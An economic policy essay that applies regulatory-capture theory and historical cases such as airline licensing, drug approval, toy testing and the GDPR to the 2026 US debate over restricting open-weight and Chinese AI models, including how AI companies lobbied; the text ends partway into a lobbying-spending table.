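Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation they operate under and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now treat it as the main statement of the idea. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from government: money, control over the entry of new competitors, power over substitute or complementary products, and help fixing prices. He thought an industry would usually prefer control over entry to money, because a cash subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it.

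George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938. Federal officials had used their power to decide which new banks could have deposit insurance to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 per cent. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen for decades, although the freight they carried grew greatly and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year.

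Stigler's most detailed case was trucking, a substitute for rail freight. In the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from them. These three factors explained about half of the variation among states in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train.

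Stigler also observed in the article that politics gives small companies more influence than they have in a market, which counts against a simple version of the entrenchment argument. When the US government gave out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. The revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act similarly spare small developers the heaviest duties.

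Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explained why an industry seldom gets everything it wants. In his model a regulator sets a price, p, to win as much political support, M, as possible. Support falls as customers pay more and rises with the industry's profit, π. The regulator chooses the price at which:

−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

In this model, a regulator weighs the support that a slightly higher price would lose among customers against the support it would gain from the industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, another small increase adds nothing to profit, so it would gain no support from the industry but would still lose some among customers. The regulator therefore sets a lower price than the monopolist would. Applied to AI, the model implies that closed developers would get less protection than they wanted if business customers, chip sellers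 and cloud companies pushed back.

Stigler believed that researchers could work out the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, because every regulation leaves somebody better off and a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

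- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong
- that the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it

An industry's motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did so. Carpenter and Moss give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who advised a railroad president in 1892 to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to see things as railroads did. Historians have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only that one person with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

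What the public interest required is the hardest of the three to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that researchers look to the statutes Congress has passed and ask whether an agency departed from them. This doesn't help much with the federal AI bills, because there is no statute yet. Critics of those bills would have to show that companies had distorted the legislation itself.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no rule would, from weak capture, which reduces the rule's benefits without eliminating them. They add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think this has been the more common worry in recent decades. The test for capture therefore applies equally to AI companies that lobby against restrictions.

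A rule can also harm small companies without any capture, because compliance costs about the same for a company of any size. It is hard to tell from market data whether capture caused the harm. For example, the economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because the public supported it or because American laws are hard to change. Carpenter had earlier built a mathematical model in which an uncaptured regulator still treats older companies more favourably because it has learned more about them.

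The remedy depends on why the rules burden small companies. If companies have captured an agency, they may later lobby successfully to remove an exemption for small competitors. If the burden is an unintended result of fixed costs, an exemption or a public subsidy for testing may be enough. But small companies that have to close, and their customers, lose just as much in either case.

### Airlines and trucking under entry control

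Before 1978, a company that wanted to fly between American states had to convince the Civil Aeronautics Board that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Being safe and solvent was not enough, and existing airlines could argue against the application. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none.

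Airlines that flew within a single state were outside the CAB's control but had to meet the same federal safety standards as the national airlines. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in 1975 compared the two groups' fares. The 338-mile flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $18.75, or about 5.5 cents a mile, while the 399-mile flight between Boston and Washington cost $41.67, or about 10.4 cents a mile. The national airlines answered that California had better weather and busier routes, which probably explains part of the difference. The comparison is still better evidence of the CAB's effect on fares than the fall in fares after 1978, because fares had already been falling for decades as aircraft improved.

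Congress removed the entry controls in 1978, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984. Midway Airlines, New York Air, People Express and America West started flying within about five years. Southwest, which had grown within Texas, outside the CAB's authority, expanded across the country. Most of the newcomers later failed or merged, and four airlines now carry roughly three-quarters of domestic passengers. Entry controls had kept competitors out, but removing them did not guarantee lasting competition, because large networks and scarce airport gates favour big airlines.

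Trucking followed the same pattern. After Congress loosened its controls in 1980, the number of licensed interstate carriers more than doubled within about a decade. Before the change, companies had paid large sums to buy existing licences from one another. A permit that anyone competent could get from the government would have had almost no resale value, so those payments are good evidence that the licences kept competitors out.

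Carpenter and Moss consider the airline case the closest thing in American history to a full demonstration of capture. In 1975 a senior Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Yet Carpenter and Moss call the proof that the airlines themselves caused this favouritism "elusive". The airlines' trade association had supported the 1938 law, and most large airlines opposed its repeal, which suggests intent. But the CAB's own leadership began dismantling the controls before Congress acted, which a thoroughly captured agency would probably not have done.

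### Airline safety certificates

Airline deregulation left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in place. A new airline still has to prove that its aircraft, crews, training and maintenance meet the agency's standards before it carries passengers. The airlines that entered the market in the 1980s did this, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Safety certification can therefore allow many new firms to enter, at least when the standards are public and an applicant who meets them gets the certificate.

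Safety certification doesn't always work well. ValuJet, a low-fare airline that started in 1993, grew very quickly, and in May 1996 one of its planes crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the airline the next month. Large companies can also gain influence over certification. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that looks more like corrosive capture than a barrier to entry. Boeing has only one large competitor, Airbus, but the cost of designing an airliner would keep most companies out even if no certificate were required.

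Kahn defended AI regulation in August 2026 by comparing it with the rules for restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them must meet food safety and labour rules that big chains probably find easier to follow. He also argued that regulation is not the main cause of concentration among car makers. The restaurant comparison somewhat understates how much AI regulation favours large developers. A chain with fifty branches gets fifty inspections, but a developer tests a model once however many customers use it, so testing costs a large developer far less per customer.

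### Drug approval after 1962

Drug approval is closer to AI testing because a company must spend a large sum testing each product before selling it. Since 1938, American companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress passed amendments in 1962 that also required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the agency's explicit approval.

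Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs built on a compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. New combinations and versions of existing compounds fell from 298 a year to 94 between the same periods, but they had already dropped from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 just before the law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how much of the decline in new drugs came from the 1962 law. He used a statistical model of the market before 1962 to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), written by critics of the agency, the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year. He then compared the benefits patients lost when effective drugs did not appear with the money they saved by not buying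 useless ones. The losses were much larger, and he put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

This method is weak because it attributes to the law every change after 1962 that the model leaves out. Britain did not require proof of effectiveness at the time, yet the number of new drugs British companies got per pound of research also fell roughly threefold over the 1960s, compared with a roughly sixfold drop in the United States. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law about doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

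Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) concluded that FDA regulation badly damaged the research productivity of smaller American drug companies, while larger ones lost less and gained sales as their smaller competitors fell behind. This is the best historical evidence that testing rules favour incumbents. Carpenter and Moss object only to treating results like this as proof of regulatory capture. Congress acted after a disaster, and a rule can help large companies even if they never asked for it.

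Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman still thinks large drug companies handle the approval process far better than small innovators, but now accepts that approval rules may be good for health on balance. Small biotechnology companies discover many of today's new drugs and often sell or license them to large companies that can pay for trials. Newcomers can therefore still discover drugs, but large companies have kept much of the control over which ones reach patients.

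### When approval helps newcomers

Testing can also make a market work better, and Peltzman's calculation gives little weight to this. Suppose half of untested drugs work and are worth $100 to a patient, and the other half are worthless. Patients who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50. If an effective drug costs $60 to produce, its maker leaves the market and only the worthless drugs remain. A trustworthy test that adds $15 per treatment would raise the maker's cost to $75, but the maker could then charge up to $100 and earn up to $25 in profit. Unknown companies have the most to gain, because patients already trust famous ones.

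Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff developed a similar model in 2010, in which approval makes consumers more willing to try new products. Consumer confidence seems to have been a real problem. The 1962 law also led the FDA to review drugs it had previously allowed on sale, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, about three in ten.

Generic drugs show that the cost of approval depends on how the law is written. Since 1984, a company selling a copy of an approved drug has only had to show that the copy delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way, without repeating the original trials. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. *Peltzman Revisited* found that when regulators further lowered the barriers to generics from 2017, many more manufacturers entered and prices fell. Easier copying also discouraged some research into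 new drugs, though consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost. The trade-off resembles the one Ball and Stout argued over for open-weight models, except that generic manufacturers must wait for patents to expire.

### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, recalled large numbers of Chinese-made toys because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required companies to have children's products tested by independent laboratories. A $500 test adds 50 cents to the cost of each toy in a run of 1,000, but almost nothing in a run of a million. Makers of wooden and handmade toys, few of whom had sold anything with lead paint, said the law could put them out of business.

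The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory for testing if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that it was protected from company pressure and would keep children at least as safe as an outside laboratory would. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could then test its toys in-house, while small competitors had to pay outside laboratories.

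This only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, though it looks like capture and many people described it that way. The standard requires evidence that Mattel's efforts moved the law away from safety, but any manufacturer could apply for the exception, and in-house testing may have been just as rigorous. In 2011 Congress excused some very small manufacturers from much of the outside testing. Only companies with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue could qualify, and they could make no more than 7,500 units of the product. The correction took three years, a long time for a company that makes a few thousand toys. No careful study appears to have measured whether the law increased the large toymakers' share of sales.

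The AI equivalent would be a rule that lets leading developers evaluate their own models while smaller ones pay for outside audits. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite by requiring annual independent audits only of large developers.

### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, is a closer match in time and technology. It imposes duties on anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, but does not require companies to get permission before entering a market.

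Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, visitor counts and hosting. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites, from just before the law applied until the end of 2018, and recorded which outside suppliers each website contacted. They used a connection that made the browser appear to be in France.

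Johnson and colleagues found that one week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers on average and mostly kept the big ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose 17 per cent across all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and by a quarter among advertising suppliers, from 348 to 436. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index falls slightly, so these two companies account for the whole increase. The later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, gives the same headline figures.

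Websites, not regulators or ordinary users, chose which suppliers to drop. This differs from the examples from economic theory, where fixed costs drove out small companies. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. An AI law that made businesses responsible for the models they use could have a similar effect. A hospital's lawyers might insist on a well-known closed service even if the law treated open weights no differently.

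By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index had returned to its earlier level, but the advertising market was still 6 per cent more concentrated than before. European regulators didn't fine this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines. If so, stricter enforcement might have made the increase in concentration last longer. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison, and they consider their short-term results more reliable than the later ones. They counted how many websites used each supplier and could not observe prices or revenue.

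### The disappearance of a million apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect on mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at about 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 per cent.

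Janßen and colleagues were more worried about the apps that never launched than the ones that left, because most of those that left had few users. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will succeed, so if half as many launch, there will eventually be about half as many hits. The data fit this, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of demand and entry, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 per cent in the long run. This estimate does not include the value of the extra privacy.

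In *Response* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, proposed that the departures instead resulted from Google's first major clean-up of old, copied and poor-quality apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it had been tightening its review process. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no comparable collapse. Europe also supplied less than 18 per cent of the revenue in Google's store, which makes it harder to believe that a European law caused a third of the world's Android apps to disappear.

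Google's clean-up of its app store explains the departures well, but it explains the fall in new apps less well. Janßen and colleagues found that entry also halved in Apple's store, which the clean-up did not affect. In both stores, the fall began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, but the market may also have been filling up already, and the total number of apps in Apple's store had been declining since 2016. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the GDPR deterred some developers, but they cannot confirm that entry fell by half worldwide.

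Small developers of adapted AI models are in a similar position to app developers in 2018. There are many of them, most have little revenue, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. If the law placed duties on everyone who modifies an open-weight model, the main loss might be products that never launch, which would be much harder to count than companies that close.

### New banks after 2010

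American regulators approved about 100 new banks a year before the financial crisis and only about one a year afterwards. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman argues that the high fixed costs imposed by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 drove out many small banks. But the number of banks had been falling since the mid-1980s, partly because states and then Congress let banks open branches more freely, which encouraged mergers.

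Two economists at the Federal Reserve, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, studied why so few new banks were opening. They estimated how openings had responded to economic conditions in the past and concluded that at least 75 per cent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation. That meant new rules could explain at most about 25 of the 99 fewer banks opening each year. A new bank earns most of its money from the difference between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors. With interest rates near zero and little demand for loans, that difference was too small to attract investors.

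Later events cast some doubt on that estimate. Short-term interest rates rose above 5 per cent in 2023, but the number of new banks stayed far below the old level. Regulation may therefore have mattered more than Adams and Gramlich thought, or customers may have moved to online lenders and other companies that do not need a bank charter. The effect of an AI law would be similarly hard to isolate. If fewer companies publish strong open-weight models after a law passes, training costs and the commercial choices of companies such as Meta could explain much of the decline.

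### Which of these a limit on weights would resemble

These cases suggest a distinction between controlling entry and certifying safety. Entry controls let officials decide whether the market needs another company, while certification lets any company sell once officials find that it or its product meets a standard. Current AI proposals include both.

| Rule | What a newcomer had to show | Could officials turn away a newcomer who met the standard? | Closest AI proposal |
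|---|---|---|---|
| CAB airline licence | That the public needed its service | Yes | Charters that need approval from Congress |
| Airline safety certificate | Safe aircraft, crews and maintenance | No | Tests before release, with published criteria |
| Drug approval since 1962 | That the drug is safe and works | No, but the trials are very expensive | Federal approval of high-risk AI systems |
| Toy testing | That an approved laboratory had tested the product | No | Independent audits |
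| GDPR | Nothing in advance | No permission needed | Reporting and documentation duties |

Jayapal's plan appears in two rows because it combines a company charter with product approval. The charters for companies worth $1 billion or more would most closely resemble airline licensing, because Congress could refuse one for any reason unless the law set a standard.

A limit on publishing weights could work like certification or like entry control. It would work like certification if the law required a test and let any developer whose model passed publish it. The closest comparison would be drug approval, where the price of the test determines how many small companies can take part. The law would become more like entry control if officials could refuse publication without published criteria, or if existing developers could object that the public already had enough models.

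A rule that prohibited publishing weights regardless of test results would resemble Stigler's truck limits, because it would restrict a substitute for the product that closed developers sell. Margarine is a clear example of this kind of rule. In 1886, after pressure from dairy farmers, Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged each manufacturer $600 a year for a licence. Some dealers were passing margarine off as butter, but clear labels would have dealt with that. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on margarine coloured yellow to ten cents a pound. The federal taxes lasted until 1950, long after fraud had stopped being a serious reason for them. An AI law requiring developers to be able to recall every copy of a model would have a similar effect, since no open-weight model could comply. However, some AI models may pose dangers that margarine never did, so the test results matter.

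A ban on Chinese models would resemble the oil import quotas that Stigler described. The government justified the quotas as national defence, and he estimated that they raised Americans' fuel costs by at least $5 billion a year. He argued that a tariff would have protected domestic supply more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the money that the quotas gave to oil companies. If a ban on Chinese weights raised prices, the remaining sellers would likewise keep the extra money.

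### Where the comparisons fail

An aviation regulator can ground an airline, and a drug regulator can order a product off the shelves. These powers let officials approve airlines and drugs despite some doubt and correct mistakes later, as they did by grounding ValuJet. Copies of model weights cost almost nothing to make, so a regulator cannot recall a model once it is published. This gives officials a reason to demand more proof before a model's release than they ask of an airline, which would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

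Free copying also changes who pays for a test. A drug company recovers the cost of its trials from sales, while a developer that publishes weights may earn nothing from the businesses that use them. If a test costs $10 million and 1,000 companies adapt the tested model, the cost comes to $10,000 each, which most could afford. But they have no obligation to pay, so the whole bill falls on the developer. The test therefore discourages publishing a model more than selling access to it, even for developers of equal size.

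Delay also matters more in AI than in the drug industry. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within about ten months of accepting the application, and the company can then often sell it for a decade or more before copies appear. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. A three-month review would barely affect a drug company, but it could use up half of an AI model's most profitable period unless every competitor had to wait as long.

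Approval may also do less to build trust in AI than in medicine. Patients want to know whether a drug works, so they will pay more for one that has passed a test. Businesses would value a test showing that a model is accurate or secure, but few would pay extra for proof that it cannot help a stranger build a weapon, because that benefit goes mainly to other people. A small open-weight developer would therefore pay for this kind of safety test and gain few customers from passing it.

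The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) could protect the established airlines because competitors could not avoid its rules on most routes, and American law still bars foreign airlines from carrying passengers between two American cities. A law that bound only American developers would still let users download Chinese weights, so it could not keep prices up for long. The nearest parallel is the airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the CAB's rules. Their low fares helped persuade Congress that the rules were costing passengers money.

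The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, because regulators can fine a business with European customers wherever it is based. An American rule on hosting companies and business users could reach foreign models in the same way. It would affect far more companies than a rule on developers, including many small ones, and they would probably fare more like the app makers than the airlines. Encryption controls in the 1990s, by contrast, were hard to enforce because the software was easy to publish and most people who wanted it had no licence that the government could revoke.

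## Who has lobbied for and against restrictions on open weights

Every large company involved stands to gain or lose money from the outcome of the dispute over open weights, so a charge of regulatory capture has to rest on what the companies asked for and what officials then did. The fullest record covers July and August 2026, when the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open-weight models and then held back. Companies had been lobbying over AI rules for three years by then, and the developers of closed models often disagreed with one another in the earlier disputes.

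### Bills and submissions, 2023 to 2026

Mistral, a French company that had made its name by publishing model weights, did some of the earliest lobbying. In 2023 it argued against binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final Act kept binding duties, with the exemption for open-source models. In February 2024, about two months after negotiators agreed on the Act, Mistral released its strongest model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral became less committed to openness once it had a closed product to sell, though the exemption may still be good policy.

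OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill should have attracted closed developers if they saw regulation as a barrier against open rivals. Meta, then the largest American publisher of weights, also opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups. Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state agency, and legislators accepted several. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that spared small developers.

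OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to disagree over state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In July 2026 they backed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI's version had none of these provisions. If the two companies were working together to shut out rivals through regulation, they would probably have wanted the same bill.

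Political donations don't follow the line between open and closed developers either. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes most state regulation of AI and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group on the other side of that debate. Brockman also gave $26 million to a fund that supports President Trump, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

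OpenAI made the clearest request on record for limits on Chinese models. In a March 2025 submission on the White House's AI action plan, it called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese-made models that threatened users' privacy or security. OpenAI then told reporters that it did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek, and that it meant the proposal as a condition for countries that wanted to buy American chips. Even that condition would have kept Chinese models out of data centres in those countries.

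### Kimi K3 and the renewed push for a ban

Officials had already drafted several plans against Chinese models by the time Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four from the previous year, on the word of unnamed sources:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
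- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

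Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, later left. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

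K3's launch revived the effort. On 19 July David Sacks, who had left the White House in March, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios quoted a source close to the administration who said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, and "allies" is a vague term.

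OpenAI and Anthropic also openly warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that one OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. An OpenAI spokesperson was milder, telling Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and calling for a national framework. In a press briefing that week, Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*). He spoke only for himself, so his denial does not cover OpenAI's lobbyists.

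By 23 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Kratsios also defended legitimate distillation and open innovation. This position allowed the administration to act against particular Chinese companies without opposing open weights in general. But if officials treated distillation as theft and sanctioned the developers who used it, American hosting companies could lose access to those developers' next models. Advocates of open weights told Axios that developers who had not distilled anything might also be harmed.

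A few officials with different priorities were making the decision. WIRED described Bessent as perhaps the most aggressive towards Chinese AI, and said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also favoured a hard line. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took a middle position. He had discussed incentives for American laboratories to publish their own weights, and on 23 July he played down K3 because it trailed the leading American models in government tests. Sacks, who still had direct access to the president, agreed with him that day. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, screened the proposals before they reached Trump, and her decision was usually final. Because so few people were involved, a company that could reach one or two of them might change the result without persuading an agency or Congress.

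### The companies that organised against a ban

Microsoft "shepherded" the industry letter defending open weights, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Mistral, and Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and Meta had kept its strongest model, Muse Spark, closed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* therefore overstated the contrast between the signatories and closed-model companies in saying that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

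Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and Amazon also joined. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). The alliance grew from about 30 members to more than 230.

A New York Times report, based on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, gave the fullest account of the private lobbying. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises it. OpenAI and Anthropic had urged restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House and secure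 their lead. They worked out a counter-argument by private message, phone and video. Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick had been debating measures including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-model developers. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign the letter, and it declined to comment to the Times. Amodei denied on 27 July that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, but the Times's sources described requests for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both accounts could be true, because he openly supports limits on Chinese companies' chips and on their distillation of American models, which could reduce the supply of open-weight models without banning them.

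OpenAI's signature is equally hard to interpret. The company may never have wanted restrictions, or it may have dropped the idea once Google and Microsoft had opposed it. Signing committed OpenAI to little, because the letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" without saying which ones.

### Who gains when models are cheap

The letter's organisers had commercial reasons for wanting cheap models. A business that uses AI pays for both the model and the chips that run it, so when the price of one falls, it can buy more of the other. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $1 pays for chips, and a business uses a billion tokens a month. It pays $10,000, of which $1,000 goes to the chip supplier. If an open model does the same work for $1.50 per million tokens, including the same $1 for chips, and the business now uses eight billion tokens, it pays $12,000,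 of which $8,000 goes to the chip supplier. The closed developer loses the $9,000 a month it kept after paying for chips.

Nvidia has a further reason to support open weights. OpenAI has designed its own chip and Anthropic is hiring a team to do the same, so Nvidia would benefit from having many customers too small to design their own, as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow, including that of academics like himself, whose research depends on open models.

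Microsoft, Google and Amazon gain from open weights as cloud providers, but Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it doesn't need to sell access to models. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in startups that buy AI and in companies that publish weights, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, both among the letter's first signatories. It has also invested in OpenAI.

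Smaller companies that build on models were more candid. Michele Catasta, the president of the programming platform Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the field would welcome. Forlini doubts the lofty language on all sides. She suggests that OpenAI opposed a ban because it feared letting the government decide which models a company may offer. Washington had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline a month earlier.

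### What the August framework left out

On 4 August officials presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House has not published it, so outsiders know its terms only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Developers would hand over a model for up to 30 days, during which their own employees would have limited access to it.

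The exemption applies to Chinese and American open models alike. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told reporters that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", because it relies on developers voluntarily submitting their models before release (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). He expected the dispute over Chinese models to continue through rules on access and government purchasing. The retreat was therefore only partial, and the officials presenting the framework also told companies that they might extend it to open-weight models later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

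The exemption fits poorly with the safety case, because the government would review closed models, which a developer can withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the argument that restrictions would entrench the leading companies persuaded some decision-makers.

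Developers of open models were unsure whether the exemption would benefit them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some expected it to help companies that were catching up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that had been through a government review. Large companies could more easily find out which view was right, because only a handful of firms were briefed directly and the rest had to rely on leaks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made in private.

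Sacks had already influenced the design of the June executive order after leaving the government. A source told Axios that he secured the 30-day limit, its voluntary character and its restriction to advanced models while others were pushing to make it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). His interventions are better documented than any private request by OpenAI or Anthropic, but he is a technology investor and was not speaking for the whole industry.

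### What the companies spent

American lobbying disclosures show how much companies spend and which subjects they raise. In them, the larger companies on the letter's side clearly outspend the other side. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter filings of three companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's.

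| Company | Federal lobbying | Period in 2026 | Signed the July letter | Source |
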